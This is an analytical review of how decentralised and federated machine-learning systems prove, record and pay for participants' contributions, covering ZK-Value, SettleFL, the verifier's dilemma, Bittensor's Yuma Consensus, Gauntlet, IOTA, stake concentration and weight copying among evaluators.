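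The proof does not cover how the buyer chose the weights. Li and colleagues let the buyer keep its weighting method secret so that clients cannot game it, and they assume that the buyer follows the protocol. A dishonest buyer could give a good client a weight close to zero, receive its update, and use the update at full strength in a private copy of the model. The published model would still match the recorded weights, and the contract would pay the client almost nothing.

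### Proving the scores

In an early approach, participants checked the scoring by repeating it instead of relying on a proof. Ma, Cao and Xiong (2021), in *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain*, replaced the server with a blockchain run by the clients. In each round, clients form random groups, and secure aggregation reveals only each group's combined update. One client calculates a Shapley value for each group and splits it equally among the members. The others repeat the calculation and reject the result if theirs differs, which works as long as most of them are honest.

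The simulation used nine clients and 5,620 images of handwritten digits. Scoring took 2 seconds with two groups and 77 seconds with nine, compared with 316 seconds for an exact calculation. But with nine groups, each group contains only one client, so every client's update is exposed. All clients also need the test data to repeat the tests.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-VALUE*, a different team from zkFL's, have one operator prove the scores. Their system, published in May 2026, is for data markets. In their example, a drug company pays a group of hospitals $1 million, and the operator secretly moves 5% of it from a small rural hospital to a large client of its own. Nobody can recalculate the scores to catch this, because privacy rules keep the patient records secret. They set four requirements for a solution:

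- Anyone can check the scores from a single published proof.
- The proof reveals nothing about the data beyond the released scores, and commitments hold all parties to the data they supplied.
- The operator does the proving, because only the operator has all the inputs and can spread the cost over many sales.
- Proving is affordable for training sets of modern size, and checking is cheap.

An exact Shapley value fails the last requirement because it involves training a new model on every possible group of training examples. A common shortcut scores each training example by whether the test examples nearest to it have the same label. This still requires computing the distance between every training example and every test example and ranking the results, and both steps take a lot of computation to prove.

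ZK-Value instead puts examples in the same bucket if they fall on the same side of each of several randomly placed planes. For a given test example, the value of a group of training examples is the fraction of its members in the test example's bucket that have the right label. An exact formula then gives each training example's Shapley value using only the size of the bucket and the number of right labels in it.

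Suppose four training images share a bucket with a test image of a 7, and three of them have the label 7. The formula gives those three 0.34 each and the fourth −0.27. The scores add up to 0.75, the fraction of the four images labeled 7. ZK-Value averages such scores over all the test examples and several sets of planes.

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training examples in 12 datasets and measured how well low scores identified them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For wrong labels, ZK-Value came within 0.033 of the nearest-neighbour shortcut on every dataset. They claim the same margin for examples with added noise, but those results range from 0.076 worse to 0.156 better.

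| Data | Training examples | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tabular datasets | 5,404 to 10,000 | 6 seconds to 2¼ minutes | 0.7 to 1.4 seconds | 356 to 680 MB |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 24 minutes | 3.7 seconds | 1.2 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 38 minutes | 4.6 seconds | 1.2 GB |

These times, on a 64-core server, are practical for a one-off sale. Such proofs are harder to use in federated learning. In ZK-Value the providers hand their raw data to the operator, which federated learning is designed to avoid, and the formula values labelled examples, not model updates. Scores based on training a real model take far longer to prove. Wang and colleagues report that a rival system needed about 50 minutes per seller to prove such scores for just 256 MNIST images.

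### Recording and paying the rewards

SettleFL, which Liang and colleagues published in February 2026, takes the scores as given and makes the server pay. It addresses the three server threats described earlier (false records, missing records and unsent payments) and a fourth from clients, who may dispute an outdated record to disrupt training or collect money they are not owed.

The server first deposits the rewards in a smart contract. It keeps a table with a row for each client and a column for each round. After each round it fills in a new column, records a commitment to the whole table on the blockchain, and sends the clients the data and a signature. A client needs the whole table to recompute the commitment, so clients also see one another's pay. The server could no longer understate each client's score in private and keep the difference.

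SettleFL has two variants. In commit-and-challenge, the contract accepts each record unchecked but holds back payment for a waiting period, during which anyone can challenge the record. The server must then prove that it added a column without changing the earlier ones, or lose its deposit. If the server proves this, the challenger loses a bond to it. In commit-with-proof, the server attaches this proof to every record, so there is no need for challenges or a waiting period.

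Neither variant proves that the newest column is correct. Clients have to check it themselves and leave if it is wrong, so a client can lose one reward, but its rewards from earlier rounds are protected.

To choose between the variants, Liang and colleagues derive an inequality. The server should attach proofs if

cost of waiting > extra blockchain fees + cost of the time spent proving

The experiments ran both variants on a public Ethereum test network, with 800 clients training on MNIST for 50 rounds. Fees were converted at February 2026 prices.

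| | Commit-and-challenge | Commit-with-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Recording 50 rounds | $0.47 | $2.08 |
| One challenge and the server's answer | $0.08 | – |
| Paying 800 clients | $3.43 | $3.43 |
| Total, with small fees for opening and closing | $4.00 | $5.54 |

Proofs added $1.54, or about a fifth of a cent per client. Producing a proof took 2 seconds on a graphics processor, or 21 seconds with the fastest program for ordinary processors. Waiting periods in similar systems often last days, so at these prices proofs are the better choice under the inequality whenever clients value getting their money days earlier at more than a fraction of a cent each. Gas was cheap that week, and at 100 times the price proofs would add $154, or 19 cents per client.

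### Who checks when cheating is rare

The cheaper variant works only if somebody checks the records. Clients that never check receive the same reward for training as those that do, which Liang and colleagues present as a convenience because clients don't have to send anything to the blockchain. They also argue that clients earn more by checking. In their example, a client earns 2 for training, the server's fine is 3 and a challenge costs 1. They calculate that an honest client, which checks, ends up with 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, and a passive one with 2.

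The calculation adds the server's fine to the client's earnings even though the server is assumed to be honest. In the same example, an honest server earns 13 and pays no fine. The client then has nothing to challenge, so it earns 2 if it is passive and 2 minus the cost of checking if it checks. Honest behaviour by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium if checking costs anything.

A client earns the bounty, its share of the server's deposit, only if the server has cheated. If the server cheats in a fraction p of rounds, checking pays for a lone checker if

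bounty > cost of checking / p + fee for a challenge

Suppose checking costs 1 cent and a challenge 4 cents.

| How often the server cheats | Bounty needed for one checker | Bounty needed if ten check and one wins it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round in 10 | $0.14 | $1.04 |
| 1 round in 100 | $1.04 | $10.04 |
| 1 round in 1,000 | $10.04 | $100.04 |
| Never | No bounty is enough | No bounty is enough |

The bounty must be less than the whole deposit, because a server that expects a challenge could have an accomplice challenge first and return the bounty to it. The part of the deposit that the challenger does not receive must therefore exceed what the server gains by cheating. If the server gains $5 by cheating and cheats once in 1,000 rounds, a lone checker needs a bounty of $10.04, so the deposit must be above $15.04, and the challenger must not receive about a third of it.

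The problem is fairly mild in SettleFL. Checking a record takes a hash and a signature, which probably cost much less than a cent, and clients have their own pay to protect. It would be much worse if clients also had to check the scores, since a Shapley estimate for ten clients requires testing 1,024 models in every round.

Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *opML* (2024) describes a way to run AI models outside a blockchain and let others dispute the results. It shows that a checker stops checking if the probability of cheating falls below c/(R + L), where c is the cost of checking, R the reward for catching a cheat and L the checker's loss from undetected cheating. If nobody checks, cheating becomes profitable again, so each side ends up choosing at random, one whether to cheat and the other whether to check.

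Heavier fines alone do not solve this. If the server gains B when it cheats undetected and loses S when it is caught, it is indifferent between cheating and honesty when clients check with probability B/(B + S). With B = $1, raising S from $9 to $99 lowers the rate of checking from 10% to 1%, but the rate of cheating stays at c/(R + L) unless the checkers' reward also rises.

*It Takes Two* (2024) proves that no incentive mechanism has an equilibrium in which the party doing the work and its checkers are always honest. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes the same problem for proofs that somebody trained a model, and notes that earlier systems typically assumed honest checkers.

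### Getting somebody to check

The published answers mostly come from work on optimistic rollups. These services process blockchain transactions in batches and, as in commit-and-challenge, post the results without proof but open to challenge. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) proposes that a contract demand proof of randomly chosen results. It proves that, with suitable settings, a rational, risk-neutral operator is always honest. It also notes that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem, because existing rollups still had centralised operators.

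Random checks would suit SettleFL well because it already has both variants. If the contract demanded a proof in a random tenth of the rounds, the server would lose money on average by cheating whenever its gain from a round was less than a ninth of its deposit. In the test with 50 rounds, five proofs would have added about 16 cents. Clients would not need to monitor the server, but the contract would have to choose the rounds after the server had recorded its table.

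*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) argues that checkers need rewards for checking, or penalties for not checking, whether or not they find anything wrong. One of its examples is Arbitrum, a rollup that requires its checkers to respond to "attention challenges" and penalises those that don't. The other is Truebit, a blockchain system that has its participants occasionally post wrong results on purpose, so that checkers regularly find something.

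In the example above, planting one error every 50 rounds would make a 54-cent bounty enough to motivate a lone checker. But a server that plants its own errors could tell an accomplice where to look. Attention challenges would require clients to pay deposits and respond on the blockchain, which SettleFL was designed to avoid.

*It Takes Two* proposes peer prediction, which pays checkers according to how their reports compare. This is difficult here because nearly every result is correct, so checkers who report "correct" without checking the result nearly always agree. The paper warns that one standard scoring rule fails when cheating becomes very rare.

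Any scheme that relies on checkers also has to withstand bribes. *Calyx* (2025), a rollup design, considers an operator that uses a smart contract to pay all the checkers to keep quiet. Each will accept a bribe larger than the reward for reporting, so either the operator's deposit must grow with the value at stake or the number of checkers must grow. For example, if a server can steal $8,000 and any of 800 clients might report it, a reward of just over $10 makes bribing them all unprofitable. If only eight clients check in time, the reward has to be over $1,000. The variant with proofs leaves the server nobody to bribe, which is another reason to pay the extra $1.54.

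### Trusted hardware

A server can also run its program in a protected part of a processor that the server's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran, and clients check the signature. Phones can check the server's program this way in *Confidential Federated Computations*. The server can use ordinary code, so it could run all 1,024 model tests without a proof that takes a lot of computation.

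In return, trusted hardware requires clients to trust the chip's manufacturer and to believe that the server's owner cannot break into a machine in its own building. A zero-knowledge proof relies instead on mathematics and, in some systems, on an honest setup. Ma and colleagues rejected trusted hardware in 2021 because it needs special equipment and extra engineering.

### What a valid proof leaves open

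Proofs and trusted hardware show that the server did the right calculation on its inputs, but the inputs can be false. In zkFL, the server proves that each signature belongs to a registered client, so if it can register invented clients, their updates pass too. The version with miners picks each round's clients at random from those registered, so a server that controls nine tenths of the registered clients will supply about nine tenths of the updates.

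In FACT, the contest that gives a prize to the middle of three cost reports, a proof that the server picked the right winners would stop it from falsely telling every client that they lost. The server could still put an invented winner in every group and keep all the real clients' fees. To do that, it must see the real reports before it writes the invented ones. If all reports had to be committed before public randomness formed the groups, invented clients would win only some of the contests.

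In ZK-Value, the operator holds everyone's data and could register a fake provider with copies of some of it. If the operator copies one of the three correctly labelled images in the example, the score of each original image drops from 0.34 to 0.26, and the fake provider receives 0.26. The proof is still valid because the operator applied the formula correctly to the committed data.

A proof can also certify a misleading score. An update forged to resemble the next change in the model gets a high similarity score, and a proof would only confirm that the score was computed correctly. Committing to a test set prevents the server from changing it later, but a set consisting mostly of zeros and ones is still unfair.

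Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that the server and clients do not collude. A colluding server could overstate an accomplice's reward in every new column of the table, and the contract would accept it, because the proof shows only that earlier columns have not changed. Other clients would see the entry but could not show that it was undeserved. To let them check, the server would also have to prove that it computed the scores correctly, using the same commitments to the updates that it combined. In martFL, the committed weights link combining to paying, but none of these systems links both to scoring.

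## Replacing the single server with many paid evaluators

Proofs cannot guarantee that a server scores clients fairly, so another approach is to have several evaluators score them separately. Each evaluator puts down a deposit, called a stake, and a fixed rule combines their scores into payments for the clients. The rule also pays the evaluators, usually more if their scores are close to everyone else's. A single evaluator can then do little harm, but a large enough coalition can still cheat.

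Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work in its own token, weights each evaluator's scores in proportion to its stake. This prevents a cheat from gaining influence by registering many fake identities, as it could if each evaluator had one vote, because splitting a stake across accounts doesn't increase its total weight. But anyone who can buy or attract enough stake can control the scores.

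### How Bittensor combines the scores

Bittensor is divided into separate markets called subnets, each with its own task. Its documents call clients "miners" and evaluators "validators". Token holders can add their tokens to an evaluator's stake in return for part of its earnings. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the rule that turns scores into payments:

1. Each evaluator divides a total weight of 1 among the clients, according to how useful it finds their work.
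2. For each client, the blockchain finds the highest weight that evaluators holding at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave the client that weight or more. This is the stake-weighted median.
3. The blockchain cuts any higher weight down to the median.
4. It multiplies each remaining weight by the evaluator's stake and adds up the results for each client. Clients are paid in proportion to these sums.
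5. Each evaluator acquires "bonds" in the clients it supported, in proportion to its stake and its weights. A penalty setting determines how far weights above the median count. Bonds change slowly, typically by mixing 10% of the new value with 90% of the old one.
6. An evaluator earns more if it holds a large share of the bonds in well-paid clients.

Clients as a group and evaluators as a group receive equal amounts.

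Suppose honest evaluators give client X a weight of 0.9 and client Y 0.1, while a coalition gives its accomplice Y the whole weight of 1. With the penalty at its maximum and the bonds settled, the rule produces these results:

| Coalition's share of stake | Y's share of client pay without the cut | Y's share with the cut | Coalition's share of evaluator pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 16% | 6% |
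| 49% | 54% | 18% | 9% |
| 51% | 56% | 100% | 91% |

Y should receive 10%, but it gets slightly more even when the coalition is a minority, because the coalition gives X nothing, which lowers X's total. The coalition's evaluators lose much of their pay by doing this, since with 40% of the stake they would have earned 40% of the evaluators' pay by scoring honestly. Once the coalition holds more than half the stake, the same rule cuts the honest evaluators' weights for X to zero, so Y receives everything.

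According to Bittensor, the one-half threshold applies to active stake, so if evaluators with 40% of the stake are inactive, a coalition needs only 30% of the total. The network's root governance can raise the threshold, which would make it harder to inflate scores but easier to keep them unfairly low. If a weight needed support from two thirds of the stake, a coalition with slightly more than one third could keep any client's score unfairly low.

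An honest majority of stake is also not enough, because participants can add their earnings to their stake, so a coalition that earns more than its share grows. Bittensor's designers simulated 512 participants, 64 of them evaluators, with 60% of the stake in honest hands. To keep that 60%, honest clients had to supply 60% of the useful work when scores did not vary at random, 67% when the scores' standard deviation was 20% of their mean, and 73% when it was 40%. The requirement rose because inflated scores are easier to hide among scores that vary a lot. With the 40% standard deviation, a coalition with 40% of the stake could grow if its clients did more than 27% of the useful work.

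Bittensor's formulas reduce only a cheating evaluator's bonds and earnings and do not confiscate its deposit, although Bittensor calls the penalty slashing. In other schemes, a server forfeits money when someone proves that it cheated.

### The early claim about 50%

Bittensor's early white paper made a simpler promise. Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021), in *BitTensor*, claimed that the network could resist collusion by up to 50% of its weight. Their rule multiplied each participant's score by a trust factor:

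trust = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (share of stake that trusts the participant − 0.5)))

The factor is 0.73 for a participant trusted by holders of 60% of the stake and 0.27 for one trusted by holders of 40%. Rao and colleagues simulated two groups whose members support only each other, one with 51% of the stake and the other with 49%. The network issues new stake worth 10% of the total in each block. The smaller group's share falls to 43% after ten blocks and about 0.01% after a hundred.

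The simulation's code does not represent honesty, so its two groups differ only in size. If the dishonest group starts with 51%, the honest group dwindles to 0.01% instead. Rao and colleagues concede that the blockchain cannot check whether a participant reports its weights honestly, and call the weights "non-auditable". They also note that a coalition only has to outgrow its largest rival, so it benefits if honest participants are scattered or idle. Their remedy is to scale down stake that is not connected to the main group.

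### How Gauntlet scores an update

Each subnet decides how its evaluators determine their scores. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system for scoring clients who train a language model together. Anyone can register as a client without approval. The clients train on public text, so Gauntlet, unlike federated learning, does not protect private data, and its evaluators can test clients on the text they trained on.

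In each round, clients publish their updates in cloud storage during a short window. An evaluator picks a few of them at random and calculates

loss score = model's error before the update − its error after a small step in the update's direction

on a random sample of text. The step is smaller than in real training, because a single client's update is noisier than the average of many.

Loss scores vary between rounds even when a client does the same thing, and testing every client in every round would take too long. Rankings within a round are more reliable, so Gauntlet ranks the clients it has tested and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games similar to chess ratings. In a simulation, a client that trained on 800,000 tokens (word fragments) per round was rated clearly higher than one that trained on 400,000. The rating of a client that paused for three rounds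 and stayed behind soon fell.

Because updates are public, a client can copy another client's update before the window closes, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. Gauntlet tries to prevent this by assigning each client its own text in every round. The evaluator compares the update's loss on that text with its loss on random text. Training usually helps a little more on the text a client has used, so an honest client, unlike a copier, tends to do better on its own text. The evaluator records the result as +1 or −1 and keeps a running average, μ, which should settle above zero for honest clients and near zero for copiers.

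The evaluator also checks that clients are working on the current model. Each client sends two values from every block of parameters, and the evaluator computes

sync score = average difference from its own copy / learning rate

Each round moves every parameter up or down by the learning rate, so the score is roughly the number of rounds a client is behind. A client fails if its score is above 3, or if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so three in a row cut it to 42% of its previous value.

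A client's final score is μ times its rating. Gauntlet subtracts the group's lowest score from each client's score, squares the result and pays clients in proportion. If the lowest score is zero, a client that scores 10 has a payment weight of 100, while ten clients that score 1 each have a combined weight of 10. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that somebody with ten processors would run one strong client instead of ten weak ones.

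Squaring the score deters splitting only if each account's score falls far enough. In this example, ten accounts would together earn more than a single account if each scored above about 3.2. Ratings come from rankings, so an account with a tenth of the computing power does not necessarily get a tenth of the score.

Duplicates are even harder to rule out. The evaluator records only whether an update does better on the assigned text, not by how much. A party with ten accounts could train one update on all ten sets of text and submit it under every name. Each set would influence the update less, so μ would be lower, but it might stay above zero. The published simulations include clients that train on more data and clients that fall behind, but not copiers or duplicates.

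### Two training runs and one chief evaluator

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, and paid the clients in real tokens. In each round, evaluators could test 5 clients, and Gauntlet combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring clients with equal weight. The trained model performed about as well as a conventionally trained model of the same size. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and the Gauntlet model scored 59.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, against 58.9% for the conventional model.

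Error fell faster than in the conventional run for the first half of training, which suggests that clients processed more data than the default script required. This is good evidence that payments encouraged effort. It is weaker evidence that the system resists cheating, because nobody knows how many clients tried to cheat. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that one bad update can do damage before the sender's score falls. They limit the damage by scaling every update to the same size.

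The evaluator with the most stake supplied the list of the 15 selected clients and the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that new clients start from. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and think a later version could decentralise both. Although the median of many evaluators' scores could protect clients' pay, a single evaluator decided whose work entered the model. A client that combined a different set of updates would drift from the evaluator's copy and fail the sync check.

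This arrangement is still more transparent than an ordinary federated server. Clients download the selected updates and combine them themselves, so the chief evaluator cannot secretly replace one. An excluded client knows that it was left out, but not whether its rating justified the exclusion.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, later used the same arrangement to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participation was open in principle but expensive, because each client needed at least eight high-end graphics processors. A single evaluator chose up to 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates and 16.9 were selected, so the evaluator rejected some updates even when there was room for them. At least 70 different clients contributed over the run.

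The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, against 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. By then, a client received a negative score if its update helped more on random text than on its own text. Lidin and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected updates were copies, sabotage or poor work.

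### IOTA checks the work by repeating it

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor training system, which checks clients by repeating some of their work instead of relying on ratings. The system divides a model's layers among clients, so that no client needs a computer large enough for the whole model. An evaluator monitors a randomly chosen client without its knowledge, reruns part of its training and compares the results.

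IOTA pays a fixed amount for each verified backward pass, the step in which a client works out how to adjust its layer. Ten accounts each doing a tenth of the work therefore earn the same together as one account doing all of it. The tradeoff is that clients have to follow the prescribed method exactly, whereas Gauntlet lets them look for better ones.

The clients that train a layer must also average their versions of it. IOTA cuts the layer into as many pieces as there are pairs of clients and assigns each piece to a pair. The two clients average the piece separately, so a client that submits false averages will not match any honest partner. In a demonstration with 50 clients, ten deceptive ones stood out clearly.

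Quinque and colleagues argue that this prevents collusion because each client knows only its own pieces. But two colluding clients could compare their lists, find the piece they share and submit the same false average for it, so checking their averages against each other would not expose them. Ten colluders among 50 clients could do this for 45 of the 1,225 pieces, or 3.7% of the layer.

IOTA also has a central orchestrator that assigns layers, decides when clients merge their work and monitors everyone. A further check would send training examples along random routes through the network and look for clients whose routes have unusually high errors. Quinque and colleagues left this check out of the first release, and its design assumes that clients in different layers do not coordinate.

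### Who holds the stake

An honest majority of stake offers little protection if a few accounts hold most of the stake. For *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Lui and Sun collected 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised-AI project.

In most subnets, a coalition of fewer than 2% of wallets could control 51% of the stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. These percentages include clients' wallets, which need little stake. Among evaluators alone, the top 1% still held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. One person can also own several wallets, so a coalition may need fewer people than wallets. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

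Lui and Sun also calculated how strongly rewards correlate with stake and with performance:

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Clients | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. For evaluators this follows directly from the rule, which pays them according to their stake. The evidence for clients is weaker. A client's own stake does not enter the formula for its pay, so the two may be related because well-paid clients accumulate stake. The performance measure is also Bittensor's own trust score, which shows how much evaluators agree about a client rather than how good its work is.

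To tie rewards more closely to performance, Lui and Sun recalculated past rewards under three alternative rules. Mixing the trust score into clients' rankings raised the correlation between rewards and performance by up to 0.36 but almost eliminated the link between rewards and stake. Adjusting how rewards are split between clients and evaluators raised the correlation with performance by about 0.04, and a small bonus for trust raised it by less than 0.01.

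Their remedy for majority attacks is to ignore any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. On past data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the holders in that data had no cap to avoid. Under a cap, a large holder could escape the limit by splitting its tokens across many wallets, which is the problem that stake-weighted voting was meant to solve.

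Other designs weight votes by behaviour. In *PoCQ* (2026), an evaluator's vote depends on its reputation, which rises when the others accept its own updates and falls when they reject them. The new reputation is

β × old reputation + (1 − β) × (1 if accepted, −1 if rejected)

and always stays between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, seven rejections in a row take an evaluator from full voting power to none. *PoCQ* treats a rejection as evidence rather than proof of cheating, since honest participants with unusual data also suffer rejections. Even so, an honest evaluator whose updates pass only half the time would lose most of its vote. A coalition that gained a majority of the reputation could reject its opponents' updates and remove their votes as well.

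### Evaluators that copy

Bittensor's best-documented abuse by evaluators is copying, which doesn't require a coalition. The rule pays evaluators for staying close to the median, and the blockchain publishes everyone's weights. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that an evaluator can therefore submit other evaluators' weights without testing any clients. Peer prediction has the same weakness, but here the reports to match are public. *Weight Copying*, from the Bittensor data site Taostats, marks suspected copiers in red for token holders and warns that copiers may have higher returns than honest evaluators.

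The operators respond by encrypting new weights for a while, so that copiers see only old ones. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* acknowledges that this works only if the weights change enough in the meantime. That is a problem for a system like Gauntlet, which smooths its ratings over many rounds to prevent abrupt changes. Encryption also cannot stop evaluators from sharing their scores with one another privately.

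Bittensor has also changed the bonds. The *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a version in which each bond between an evaluator and a client adjusts at its own speed, depending on performance and on differences from the consensus. In August 2025, TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reported a staking firm's claim that the gap in returns between copiers and other evaluators was now negligible. The firm was promoting its service, and credited its own balancing system as well as the network's defences. Bittensor's page on weight copying, updated in August 2026, still advises subnet owners on how to prevent it.

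### Who can change the rule

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Gauntlet and Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who co-wrote both the early white paper and the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people manage the keys that authorise upgrades, and Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controls all three. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing its moderators' powers, withdrawing its infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours.

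Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He denied that he could suspend payments, and said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets were not running. He said the sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams and affected the subnets' payments as any other trade would. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism of Covenant, and said he did not know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the claim about the upgrade keys.

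Even by Steeves's account, a large token holder can reduce the payments to a whole subnet by selling, however its evaluators rate the work. The dispute over the keys matters more for the 50% guarantee, because whoever controls upgrades could change the threshold, the penalty or the median rule without holding a majority of the stake.
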